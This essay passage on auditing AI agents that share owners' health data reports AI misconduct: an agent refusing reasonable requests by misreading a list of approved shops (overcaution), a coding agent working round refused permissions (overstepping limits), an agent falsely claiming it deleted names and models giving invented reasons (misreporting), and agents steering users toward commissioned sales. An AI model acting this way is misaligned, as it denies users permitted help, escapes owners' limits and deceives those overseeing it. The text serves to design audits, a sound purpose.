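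Standing instructions let people answer many similar requests at once. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a system that lets people approve a limited range of similar actions together. Of the 16 participants, 13 normally clicked "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. With the new system, participants set a limited permission in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% under ordinary prompts, and earlier permissions covered 41.9% of the agent's actions without another question. Sixteen people are too few to give precise rates. Still, approving "glucose readings, for university diabetes studies, until the end of 2027" takes no longer than approving "always", and it does much less damage if the owner wasn't paying full attention.

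### Rights are not costs

A deeper objection is that the rule treats an absolute refusal as one that can be outweighed. If the refusal cost is high enough, the formula will favour sharing anyone's psychiatric record, even when the owner has said "never".

Hard limits deal with most of this. The agent applies them before it calculates anything, and no value of p or of the public benefit can override them. They should include:

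- whatever the law forbids, or allows only with the owner's own answer;
- data, recipients and purposes that the owner has ruled out;
- releases that could endanger someone else, such as a person in hiding at the owner's address;
- pools that have failed a check the owner regards as essential.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that a written policy should define which steps are high-impact and tie them to specific tools, because a model might guess wrongly from the wording of a request. For a data agent, the program that releases files could keep the mental health folder closed until the owner confirms, regardless of the language model's confidence. The confirmation request should name the exact step, such as "send two antidepressant prescriptions from 2021 to this university", because "Are you sure?" does not tell the owner what they are approving.

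The objection still has some force within those limits. A threshold of 0.99 allows up to 1% of releases to be wrongful, so if a million agents shared at exactly that level, 10,000 people could have their data wrongfully released. A developer can't accept that risk for owners, but owners can accept it for themselves by writing a standing instruction, knowing that the agent will sometimes misread it.

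### Small releases add up

With a release cost of 5, an agent would share whenever p is above 0.80. If it shares 20 times at p = 0.95 and its errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one release is wrongful. If the agent has misunderstood the owner, all 20 releases may be wrongful.

Pieces of data can also reveal more together than separately. *Sharing Personal Data via Incentive-based Negotiation* (Kuru, Aydogan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of location and occupation, which may each be fairly harmless but together can reveal a person's employer. Its model therefore bases the privacy cost of an offer on the worst single item or combination rather than the average, because adding harmless fields doesn't make a dangerous one safer to share.

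Their model covers one offer at a time, but a data agent should apply the same idea to everything the recipient may already have. If one study holds the owner's glucose readings and another holds the dates of their antidepressant prescriptions, a company that works with both could match them, so the second contribution carries a greater privacy risk than it would have alone. The agent should also set a yearly limit on how much it shares without asking, alongside its running total for differential privacy, and ask the owner when it reaches that limit.

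### Negotiating with the pool

So far the agent has responded to terms that the university wrote. It could also propose its own, and some experimental evidence suggests that people do better this way. Kuru and colleagues had 60 people negotiate with a software agent representing a phone company. Each offer named the data, how long the company could keep using it, whether third parties would get it, and a reward such as free call minutes. Participants could only accept or reject the company's offers in one session, but could make counter-offers in the other.

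| Result | Accept or reject | Counter-offers |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that ended in agreement | 49 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Average value to the participant (out of 100) | 38.56 | 48.08 |
| Average rounds of offers | 27.9 | 13.2 |

The company did about equally well with and without counter-offers. Sessions with counter-offers took around a fifth longer, and 28% of participants got a better result without them. The gains from counter-offers went mainly to people who cared about privacy.

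The participants negotiated for themselves, so the experiment does not show that software would do as well on their behalf. It is still somewhat encouraging, because the values the researchers calculated from people's stated preferences usually matched how those people rated the offers. The setting is a bigger difference, because a phone company can trade free minutes for a year of someone's location data, while a university usually has no reward to offer and needs comparable data from everyone. Bargaining with a research pool would mostly be about which fields to share, in how much detail, through what form of access and until when. Spadea and colleagues suggest that agents could also propose a stricter privacy budget.

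The wording of a counter-offer, like the label on an incomplete list, shouldn't reveal what it leaves out. The agent can offer "diabetes drugs only" whether or not the owner's record contains anything else. A pool could help by publishing two or three packages to choose from.

The agent also needs to recognize when to stop negotiating. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused a coding agent several permissions, saw it continue by another route, and could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set. If the owner refuses request A because they dislike the study, offering fewer fields does not address their objection. The agent should find out whether the owner objects to the data, the recipient or the purpose. Unless the owner suggests it, the agent should reopen the negotiation only if the objection is to the data.

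### What withdrawal can achieve

Participants are often promised that they can withdraw at any time, but withdrawal can mean different things. *How can I leave the programme?*, from the British health research programme Our Future Health, describes two options. After a partial withdrawal, the programme collects nothing more but can keep analysing what it has. After a full withdrawal, it destroys the person's data and samples, apart from what it must keep for purposes such as auditing. Neither option removes the person's data from research that has already used it.

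UK Biobank offers three levels of withdrawal, from no further contact to no further use. About 10,000 participants have asked the biobank not to contact them but let it keep using their data. As a result, it couldn't contact them when it wrote to participants about the listings on the Chinese marketplace. An owner who wants fewer letters could have their agent give the pool the agent's address for such warnings, so that the owner still learns of them.

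Withdrawal also takes time. Of the 276 people who had asked to withdraw by 22 May 2026, 109 had not yet decided what they wanted and nine had changed their minds after talking to staff. The biobank then has to remove the person's data from every project. According to UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP*, researchers on its platform could do this voluntarily from October 2025, and the company that runs the platform planned to enforce it from 1 April 2026. The company gives each project at least two weeks' notice, then blocks the shared files containing that person's data until the researchers update them, which takes a day or two.

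The copies that researchers downloaded in earlier years have no such switch. The biobank's contract lets it audit whether an institution has deleted its copy, and its oversight committee now wants it to carry out those audits. But Luc Rocher, who studies re-identification, points out in the Science Media Centre's collection that audits can't recover data that has already leaked online.

Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the marketplace listings to argue that pools should keep overseeing how researchers use data after granting access. An agent can do a little of this by watching for leaks, new partners and changed terms, and alerting its owner to problems. If a condition is no longer met, the agent could suspend access under a standing instruction but, as with the sale of 23andMe, leave any permanent deletion to the owner.

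The agent should take these differences into account when it first sets the release cost. If the records stay in the owner's store, withdrawal prevents every later query, so a lower release cost is reasonable. If the recipient gets a copy, a promise that the owner can withdraw at any time should hardly lower the release cost.

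## Auditing the agent

An owner who looks through a list of everything the agent has shared might spot a recipient they don't recognise. But the list won't reveal whether the agent turned down studies the owner would have liked, or described its maker's business partners a little more warmly than everyone else. It also doesn't cover what happens to the data inside the pool. These failures leave different evidence, so an audit has to answer four separate questions. (In the table, the operator is the company that supplies and runs the agent.)

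| Question | Procedure | Evidence needed | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent stay within its authority? | Trace every release back to a permission | Consent records, the agent's log and the server's log | No release without a permission, and no gaps |
| Did it match the owner's informed preference? | Ask owners again about a random sample of past decisions | The owners' new answers | Under 1% of releases and 20% of refusals wrongful, with 95% confidence |
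| Did it favour its operator? | Send matched requests that differ only in their tie to the operator | Acceptance rates and a list of the operator's paying partners | An advantage for partners of under five percentage points, with 95% confidence |
| Did the pool keep its promises? | Check its register, try to export test records, inspect recipients | Lists of projects, export logs and proof of deletion | No unexplained use and no test record outside the pool |

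The 1% and 20% come from the thresholds for sharing and refusing request A. The five-point limit is a matter of judgement, so the auditor should publish it before testing.

### A consent record for request A

ISO/IEC TS 27560, *Privacy technologies* (2023), is a specification that defines a common structure for consent records. It has been free to download since 2025, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC TS 27560*. Serbia's standards institute, ISS, lists a revision as a committee draft in June 2026 in *Structure of Personally Identifiable Information (PII) Processing Records*.

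Pandit, Krog and Lindquist (2024), in *Consent Records and Receipts as per ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 using DPV*, go through the fields and mark the mandatory ones. Suppose the owner agreed to request A but refused to include the antidepressants. The main fields might look like this:

| Section | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Record number, format version, person | 0147, first edition, a code that stands for the owner |
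| Processing | Notice and language | The university's information sheet, version 3, in English |
| Processing | Purpose | One named study of glucose control in type 1 diabetes |
| Processing | Personal data | Ten years of glucose readings, and diabetes prescriptions |
| Processing | Storage place and period | The named secure processing environment, until 31 December 2027 |
| Processing | Other recipients | None |
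| Processing | How to withdraw | Through the agent or the study office |
| Parties | Name, address, contact | The university and its data protection officer |
| Events | What happened, when, by whom | The owner gave explicit consent on 3 June 2027 at 18:42 |
| Added for the agent | Authority | The owner's answer to question 14, version 6 of the owner's rules, and the agent's software version |

The last row is an addition, which the specification allows. None of the fields that Pandit and colleagues list covers the instructions given to software acting for a person. The university's copy should leave this row out, because question 14 mentions the antidepressants.

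The specification calls the copy a consent receipt. A receipt needs only two fields, a receipt number and the format version, so a university could send one that is valid but nearly useless. The agent should ask for the full contents and compare them with its own record.

A complete consent record doesn't prove that the consent was valid. Pandit, Lindquist and Krog (2024) point out in *Implementing ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 Consent Records and Receipts for GDPR and DGA* that the record links to the notice but doesn't have to show how it appeared to the person. An auditor who wants to know whether "yes" was preselected needs to see the screen, so the agent should save a screenshot of each question it asks.

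### Comparing the agent's log with the server's

The W3C Community Group's *How to Use Solid* describes a simple way to log an agent's actions. Before each action, the agent checks the owner's pod for a current consent record. If there isn't one, it stops and notifies the owner. Otherwise, it records the intended action in a folder where it can add entries but can't change or delete them. The guide suggests that owners check the log for actions they didn't authorise, recipients they don't know (a possible sign of prompt injection) and gaps in the log.

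Gaps are hard to find in a single log, because an agent that skips an entry leaves nothing to see. The server that holds the data can keep a second log, which the agent doesn't write. For request A, the two might fit together like this:

| Time | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June, 09:10 | Agent | Request received, full text saved |
| 3 June, 09:12 | Agent | Predicted approval: 60% for the full request, 98% without the antidepressants |
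| 3 June, 18:42 | Agent | Owner agrees to the smaller version, record 0147 |
| 3 June, 18:43 | Agent | About to grant access to two files |
| 3 June, 18:43 | Server | Grant created for the university |
| 4 June, 10:05 | Server | The secure environment's software reads the glucose file |

A short program can check every log entry, so auditors don't need to sample. Each read must be covered by a grant, and each grant by a consent record or standing instruction that was in force at the time. The agent fails the audit if it released data without permission even once.

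Inrupt's Solid server does not log reads by default, according to Inrupt's *Auditing*, so an auditor who finds no reads has to check that read logging was on. The server may also deliver the same log message twice, and an auditor who counts both copies would overcount the reads.

*Assessing the Solid Protocol in Relation to Security & Privacy Obligations* (2022) found that the Solid specification did not define an effective logging system. It argued that to be valid in court, logs need cryptographic protection against tampering or a trusted third party to hold them. The third party could be the pod's host, using a database that even the owner can't alter. That restriction is sensible because a university accused of reading too much would have good reason to question a log the owner could change.

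### Why the agent's explanation isn't enough

An auditor could also ask the agent why it released a file. A language model will usually give a sensible answer, but it composes that answer after the decision, and the answer may have little to do with how it decided. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites an experiment in which the position of the correct option in earlier examples influenced models' answers. The models never mentioned this and gave other plausible reasons. Agents can also be wrong about what they have done. The same paper describes an agent that said it had deleted some names, when it had only removed them from one file and could still see them in the current session.

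An auditor can check a decision that follows fixed rules by running it again. The agent saves the request, the owner's rules at the time and the program version, and the same inputs must produce the same decision. This works well when a language model only turns the request into a standard form and a simpler program compares the form with the owner's rules. The auditor reruns the comparison for every decision and has people check a sample of the forms against the original requests. A system like ARIEL would also have to save its rankings of data and recipients, because a language model produces them and might rank things differently next time.

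The language model's step is harder to replay. The same model can answer differently on another day, and its supplier may have withdrawn it. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of what 41 language models recommend for mental health problems, urges people to set up standard audits before older models disappear, so that later models can be compared with them. While a model is available, the auditor can change one detail of a request at a time and see whether the decision changes. This is better evidence of what influenced the model than its own explanation.

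### Asking the owners again

Consent records can't show whether the agent guessed its owner's wishes correctly. To find out, the auditor takes a random sample of past decisions and asks the owner to decide each request as if it were new. The owner sees the facts available at the time and an explanation of the risks, but not what the agent predicted or did. If they knew, some owners would probably defer to the agent or accept a release because it was too late to stop. The sample should include releases that owners approved themselves, since a tired owner may have approved something they didn't want.

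The size of the sample depends on how low an error rate the auditor wants to demonstrate. If the true error rate is e, the chance that n independent decisions are all right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, an agent would get 299 decisions right in a row slightly less than 5% of the time. So if the auditor checks 299 decisions and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Each error they find raises the number they need:

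| Errors found | Decisions needed to show a rate below 5% | Decisions needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

One owner can't audit an agent alone, since even 20 correct decisions are consistent with an error rate of nearly 14%. The auditor has to pool cases across owners, preferably one from each, because an agent that misunderstands an owner will repeat the mistake in that owner's other cases. At ten minutes per answer, 299 cases take about 50 hours of owners' time, which is not much for an agent with a million users.

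As with calibration, a low average error rate can hide serious errors. If the agent gets 10% of releases wrong for one owner in twenty and none wrong for the rest, the average is 0.5%, which is within the pass mark. Errors involving sensitive data can be missed too. If only 30 of the 299 releases involved mental health and none were wrong, the auditor can conclude only that the error rate for such data is below about 10%. The auditor should therefore draw a separate full-sized sample for each kind of data where a mistake would do serious harm.

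Refusals need a smaller sample because the pass mark is looser. An agent passes if no more than 13 of 100 sampled refusals are wrongful.

Owners also change their minds, so a standard of zero errors is unrealistic. If 3% of people give a different answer the second time for no particular reason, a perfect agent would appear to make about nine errors in 299 decisions. To correct for this, the auditor should ask again everyone who disagreed with the agent and a random sample of those who agreed. Rechecking only the disagreements would understate the agent's errors, because some of the owners who agreed with it would also change their answers if asked again.

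### Testing for loyalty with matched requests

A disloyal agent can pass both of these audits. Suppose 1,000 studies would suit an owner who has time for five. If the agent always picks studies run by its operator's partners, it still releases only data the owner is happy to share, and it has permission for every release.

To test whether payments to the operator affect the agent's decisions, the auditor sends the agent pairs of requests with the same purpose, data, safeguards and type of recipient. The recipient pays the operator in only one request of each pair. The auditor should use test accounts with invented owners, so that no real person spends time considering a study that doesn't exist, and should mix the test requests with ordinary ones so that the operator can't easily recognise them.

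If the agent accepts 90% of requests from partners and 80% of the others, the auditor needs about 200 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference between 90% and 85% takes nearly 700 per group. Because an audit can miss a real difference, the agent passes only if the results rule out an advantage for partners of more than five percentage points. An agent that accepts 90% of requests from both groups would pass only about half the time with 200 requests per group, and about 80% of the time with about 450.

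*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) ran a similar test on AI travel agents. One language model, told that it was selling for commission, wrote sales messages for trips. A second model, playing the traveller, read either that message or a plain factual description of the same trip, and a fixed rule then decided whether the traveller accepted. Over 143 pairs, the sales messages raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points. With a different model as the traveller, the increase was 3.50 points, too small to be conclusive with 143 pairs. In a larger run of 270 pairs, eight decisions changed, all in favour of the sale. If changes in either direction were equally likely, that would happen about once in 256 tries.

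The travellers were simulated, and Liu chose trips they were close to accepting or rejecting, so real customers would probably change their decisions less often. The two messages differed in style as well as commission, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from the commission. An auditor of data agents should have the same agent write both versions.

Liu's subject is still the most relevant here, because an agent that asks its owner about most medical requests makes few decisions in which it could favour anybody. It has many more chances to do so in the sentence or two it writes to describe each study. The auditor should therefore compare the acceptance rates, the descriptions, the order of the requests and how often the agent asks about them.

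Owners are unlikely to notice this kind of steering. Liu cites two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people choosing e-books, a fifth of which were sponsored. People picked a sponsored book 61.2% of the time with an AI assistant and 22.4% with ordinary search, and most didn't detect the steering.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models and found that a short instruction from the user removed the effect in all of them, although harmful sponsored products remained a problem. An operator could add a similar instruction only during the audit, so auditors need to test the agent that customers actually get and see the operator's hidden instructions.

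### The Loyal Agent Evals

*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), commissioned by the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative, is the closest thing to a ready-made loyalty test. Its approach is to write an agent's duties into a contract and then test whether the agent's visible behaviour complies with them. The agent must carry out what the user asks, stay within the user's limits, act with care, put the user's interests first and disclose conflicts of interest. It must also give the user a chance to confirm a purchase, a duty that reflects a US law on electronic transactions.

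The April 2026 version has 47 invented scenarios, 40 about consumers and 7 about businesses. In one, a user wants a television for under $800, and the agent would earn a 3% commission from one brand. Seven simple programs check for specific behaviour, such as asking for confirmation, and a language model judges whether the response as a whole is what a loyal agent would have given. Greenwood tested GPT-4o mini with the contract in its instructions and used GPT-4o as the final judge.

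| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement, consumer scenarios | 33 of 40 passed |
| Overall judgement, business scenarios | 7 of 7 passed |
| Chance to confirm | 47 of 47 passed |
| Conflict of interest | 3 of 3 passed |

Only three scenarios tested conflicts of interest, which are central to loyalty. By the same calculation as before, three passes out of three are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63%. In one of the three, the agent passed even though it didn't explicitly disclose links to sellers, as it should have. The perfect score for confirmation is also less impressive than it looks, because it includes scenarios with nothing to confirm. Greenwood had already fixed a similar fault in the conflict test, which used to give a pass when a scenario contained no conflict.

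All seven failures were refusals of reasonable requests. The agent wouldn't estimate the value of a 2018 Honda Civic or recommend a restaurant, because it mistook a list of approved shops for a list of everything it could do. A data agent with a similar misunderstanding would wrongly refuse requests but still pass a test that checked only for leaks.

No one can tell from the results whether a current data agent is loyal. The test used GPT-4o mini, an old model, in place of a finished product, none of the listed tests covers contributing data to research, and nobody has measured how much the judge's scores vary from run to run. Greenwood also couldn't pin either model to a dated version, so the test can't be repeated exactly. The method is more useful than the results, and anyone can copy and extend it because the code and scenarios are public.

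Greenwood also surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on 19 April 2026. None included a duty of loyalty, even for paying subscribers. None expressly ruled out an agency relationship with the user either, although the business terms of OpenAI and xAI did. The consumer terms mostly put the risk on users through warnings and limits on liability. Anthropic, for example, capped its liability at the greater of $100 and six months' payments. A company that builds a data agent on one of these models can still promise more in its own contract. Without such a promise, an auditor can report that an agent favoured its operator, but the owner may have no agreement to enforce.

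### Checking the pool

An agent can do part of this audit itself. If a pool publishes a register of projects, the agent can look up each project that uses its owner's data and compare the purpose, dates and recipients with the consent record. The *SPECIAL Policy Log Vocabulary*, from the Vienna University of Economics and Business, provides standard terms for logging how organisations process and share data, so that software can check the logs against people's consent. But the pool writes its own register and logs, and these can be wrong. For example, if a postgraduate used a colleague's login, the logs would show the colleague's name.

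Planted records give the auditor independent evidence. The pool adds a few invented participants to the data, different ones for each project. If one turns up in a file for sale, the pool can tell which project the file came from. This might have helped in the third UK Biobank case, where the evidence pointed to two different projects, though sellers who alter the data could remove or disguise the planted records. The pool has to remove the invented participants from the final results, particularly in a small registry. An agent should never plant false readings in its own owner's data, because the researchers would have no way to know to ignore them.

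The auditor can also use planted records to test the output checks. Working from a researcher's account, the auditor hides some of the records in a chart, a table or a trained model and tries to export it. If the checks stop all 59 of 59 varied attempts, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such attempts would succeed. A real thief may be more inventive than the auditor, so passing this test is a minimum requirement.

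Inspections are for what happens outside the pool. UK Biobank had allowed about 1,500 institutions to take copies, and visiting them all would be very expensive. If an auditor picked 59 at random and all of them could show that they had deleted their copies, it would be likely that fewer than 5% of all the institutions, or fewer than about 75, could not. Inspectors should check deletion logs and backups, and compare account activity with staff records to find shared logins. Even a thorough inspection can miss a copy on somebody's laptop.

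### Warning signs between audits

Some problems can't wait for the next audit. The operator should watch for changes in how often the agent shares, refuses and asks, and look into any of the following:

- The refusal rate jumps after a model update.
- The agent suddenly asks much less often.
- Owners approve requests within a second or two.
- One group of owners gets far more refusals than another.
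- Requests from the operator's partners succeed unusually often.

Monitoring live decisions is a slow way to catch a bad update. If the refusal rate rises from 10% to 15%, the operator needs nearly 700 decisions before the update and another 700 after it to be reasonably sure of seeing the change. It is better to run the new model on saved requests before release and examine each decision that differs from the old model's.

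A difference in refusal rates between groups is a reason to investigate, not proof of unfairness. Suppose the agent refuses 30% of requests for Black owners and 15% for white owners. If owners in both groups would have made the same decisions as the agent, it is correctly following their wishes. If Black owners would have refused only 15%, the agent is excluding people who wanted to take part and making research less representative. The auditor can distinguish these cases only by asking the owners again and comparing the rates of wrongful refusal in each group. This requires data on ethnicity, which owners should be free to withhold and the agent itself shouldn't see.

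### Who should audit, and who should pay

Nobody is well placed to do all four audits.

| Auditor | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | Spotting unknown recipients and unwanted releases | Sees too few decisions to measure errors or bias |
| A commercial certifier | Checking logs and replaying decisions | Wants the operator's business next year |
| A regulator | Demanding records and inspecting pools | Limited staff, and unclear powers over agents that people run at home |
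| A consumer body | Sending matched requests from ordinary accounts | Can't force operators to hand over logs or hidden instructions |

Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a workshop on who could certify loyal agents, held with the GliaNet Alliance, which promotes loyalty pledges. Participants suggested Consumer Reports itself, a new professional association, or a movement similar to B Corp, which certifies companies for their social and environmental conduct. They disagreed about whether certification should have three levels or a single standard, and about whether a loyal agent must actively advance its user's interests or only avoid harm. They also discussed a "Loyal Agent" trustmark for products.

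A single trustmark would hide cases where an agent has perfect consent records but still favours its operator, so certifiers should publish the four results separately, with the number of cases behind each. Consumer Reports would have a conflict of interest if it certified data agents, because its app Permission Slip acts for consumers in a related market. Greenwood notes that Consumer Reports' general user agreement denies any fiduciary relationship with users.

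Operators should pay for audits, since they profit from the agents, but they shouldn't choose the auditor. They could pay into a common fund according to how many owners they serve, and a regulator or an elected panel of owners could assign auditors and change them every few years. Research pools shouldn't pay for audits of agents, because pools gain when agents approve too many contributions. A data trust or cooperative that relies on the software could commission its own audit and require access to the logs in the contract.

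### Keeping the audit from becoming a leak

A log of refusals can be as revealing as the data, since it shows what the owner wanted to hide. *White paper on cybersecurity in the healthcare sector. The HEIR solution* (2023) recommends giving different people different views of such a log. An administrator investigating suspicious activity might see everything, while others get only a summary of the requests. The design stores the log on a blockchain, which makes tampering detectable. For a personal agent, storing only a digital fingerprint of each entry there would be safer, because nobody can delete what is on the blockchain.

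Auditors rarely need to remove the log from the owner's store. They can send a checking program there that returns only a list of failures, then ask the owner's permission before examining any failure in detail. For the preference audit, the owner's device can compare the new answer with the agent's decision and report only whether they matched and how sensitive the data was. The operator also needs to protect its own systems. Inrupt notes that since version 3.5 its server no longer encrypts the audit messages it passes to other software, so anyone who can read that channel can read the log.

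Differential privacy would protect owners if the auditor published many detailed results, but it is a poor fit for a test that depends on finding no errors. If the added noise turned a count of zero into one, the auditor would need 473 decisions instead of 299. It is simpler to let a trusted auditor see the exact count, publish it only for large groups, and delete the individual answers once the period for challenging the result ends.
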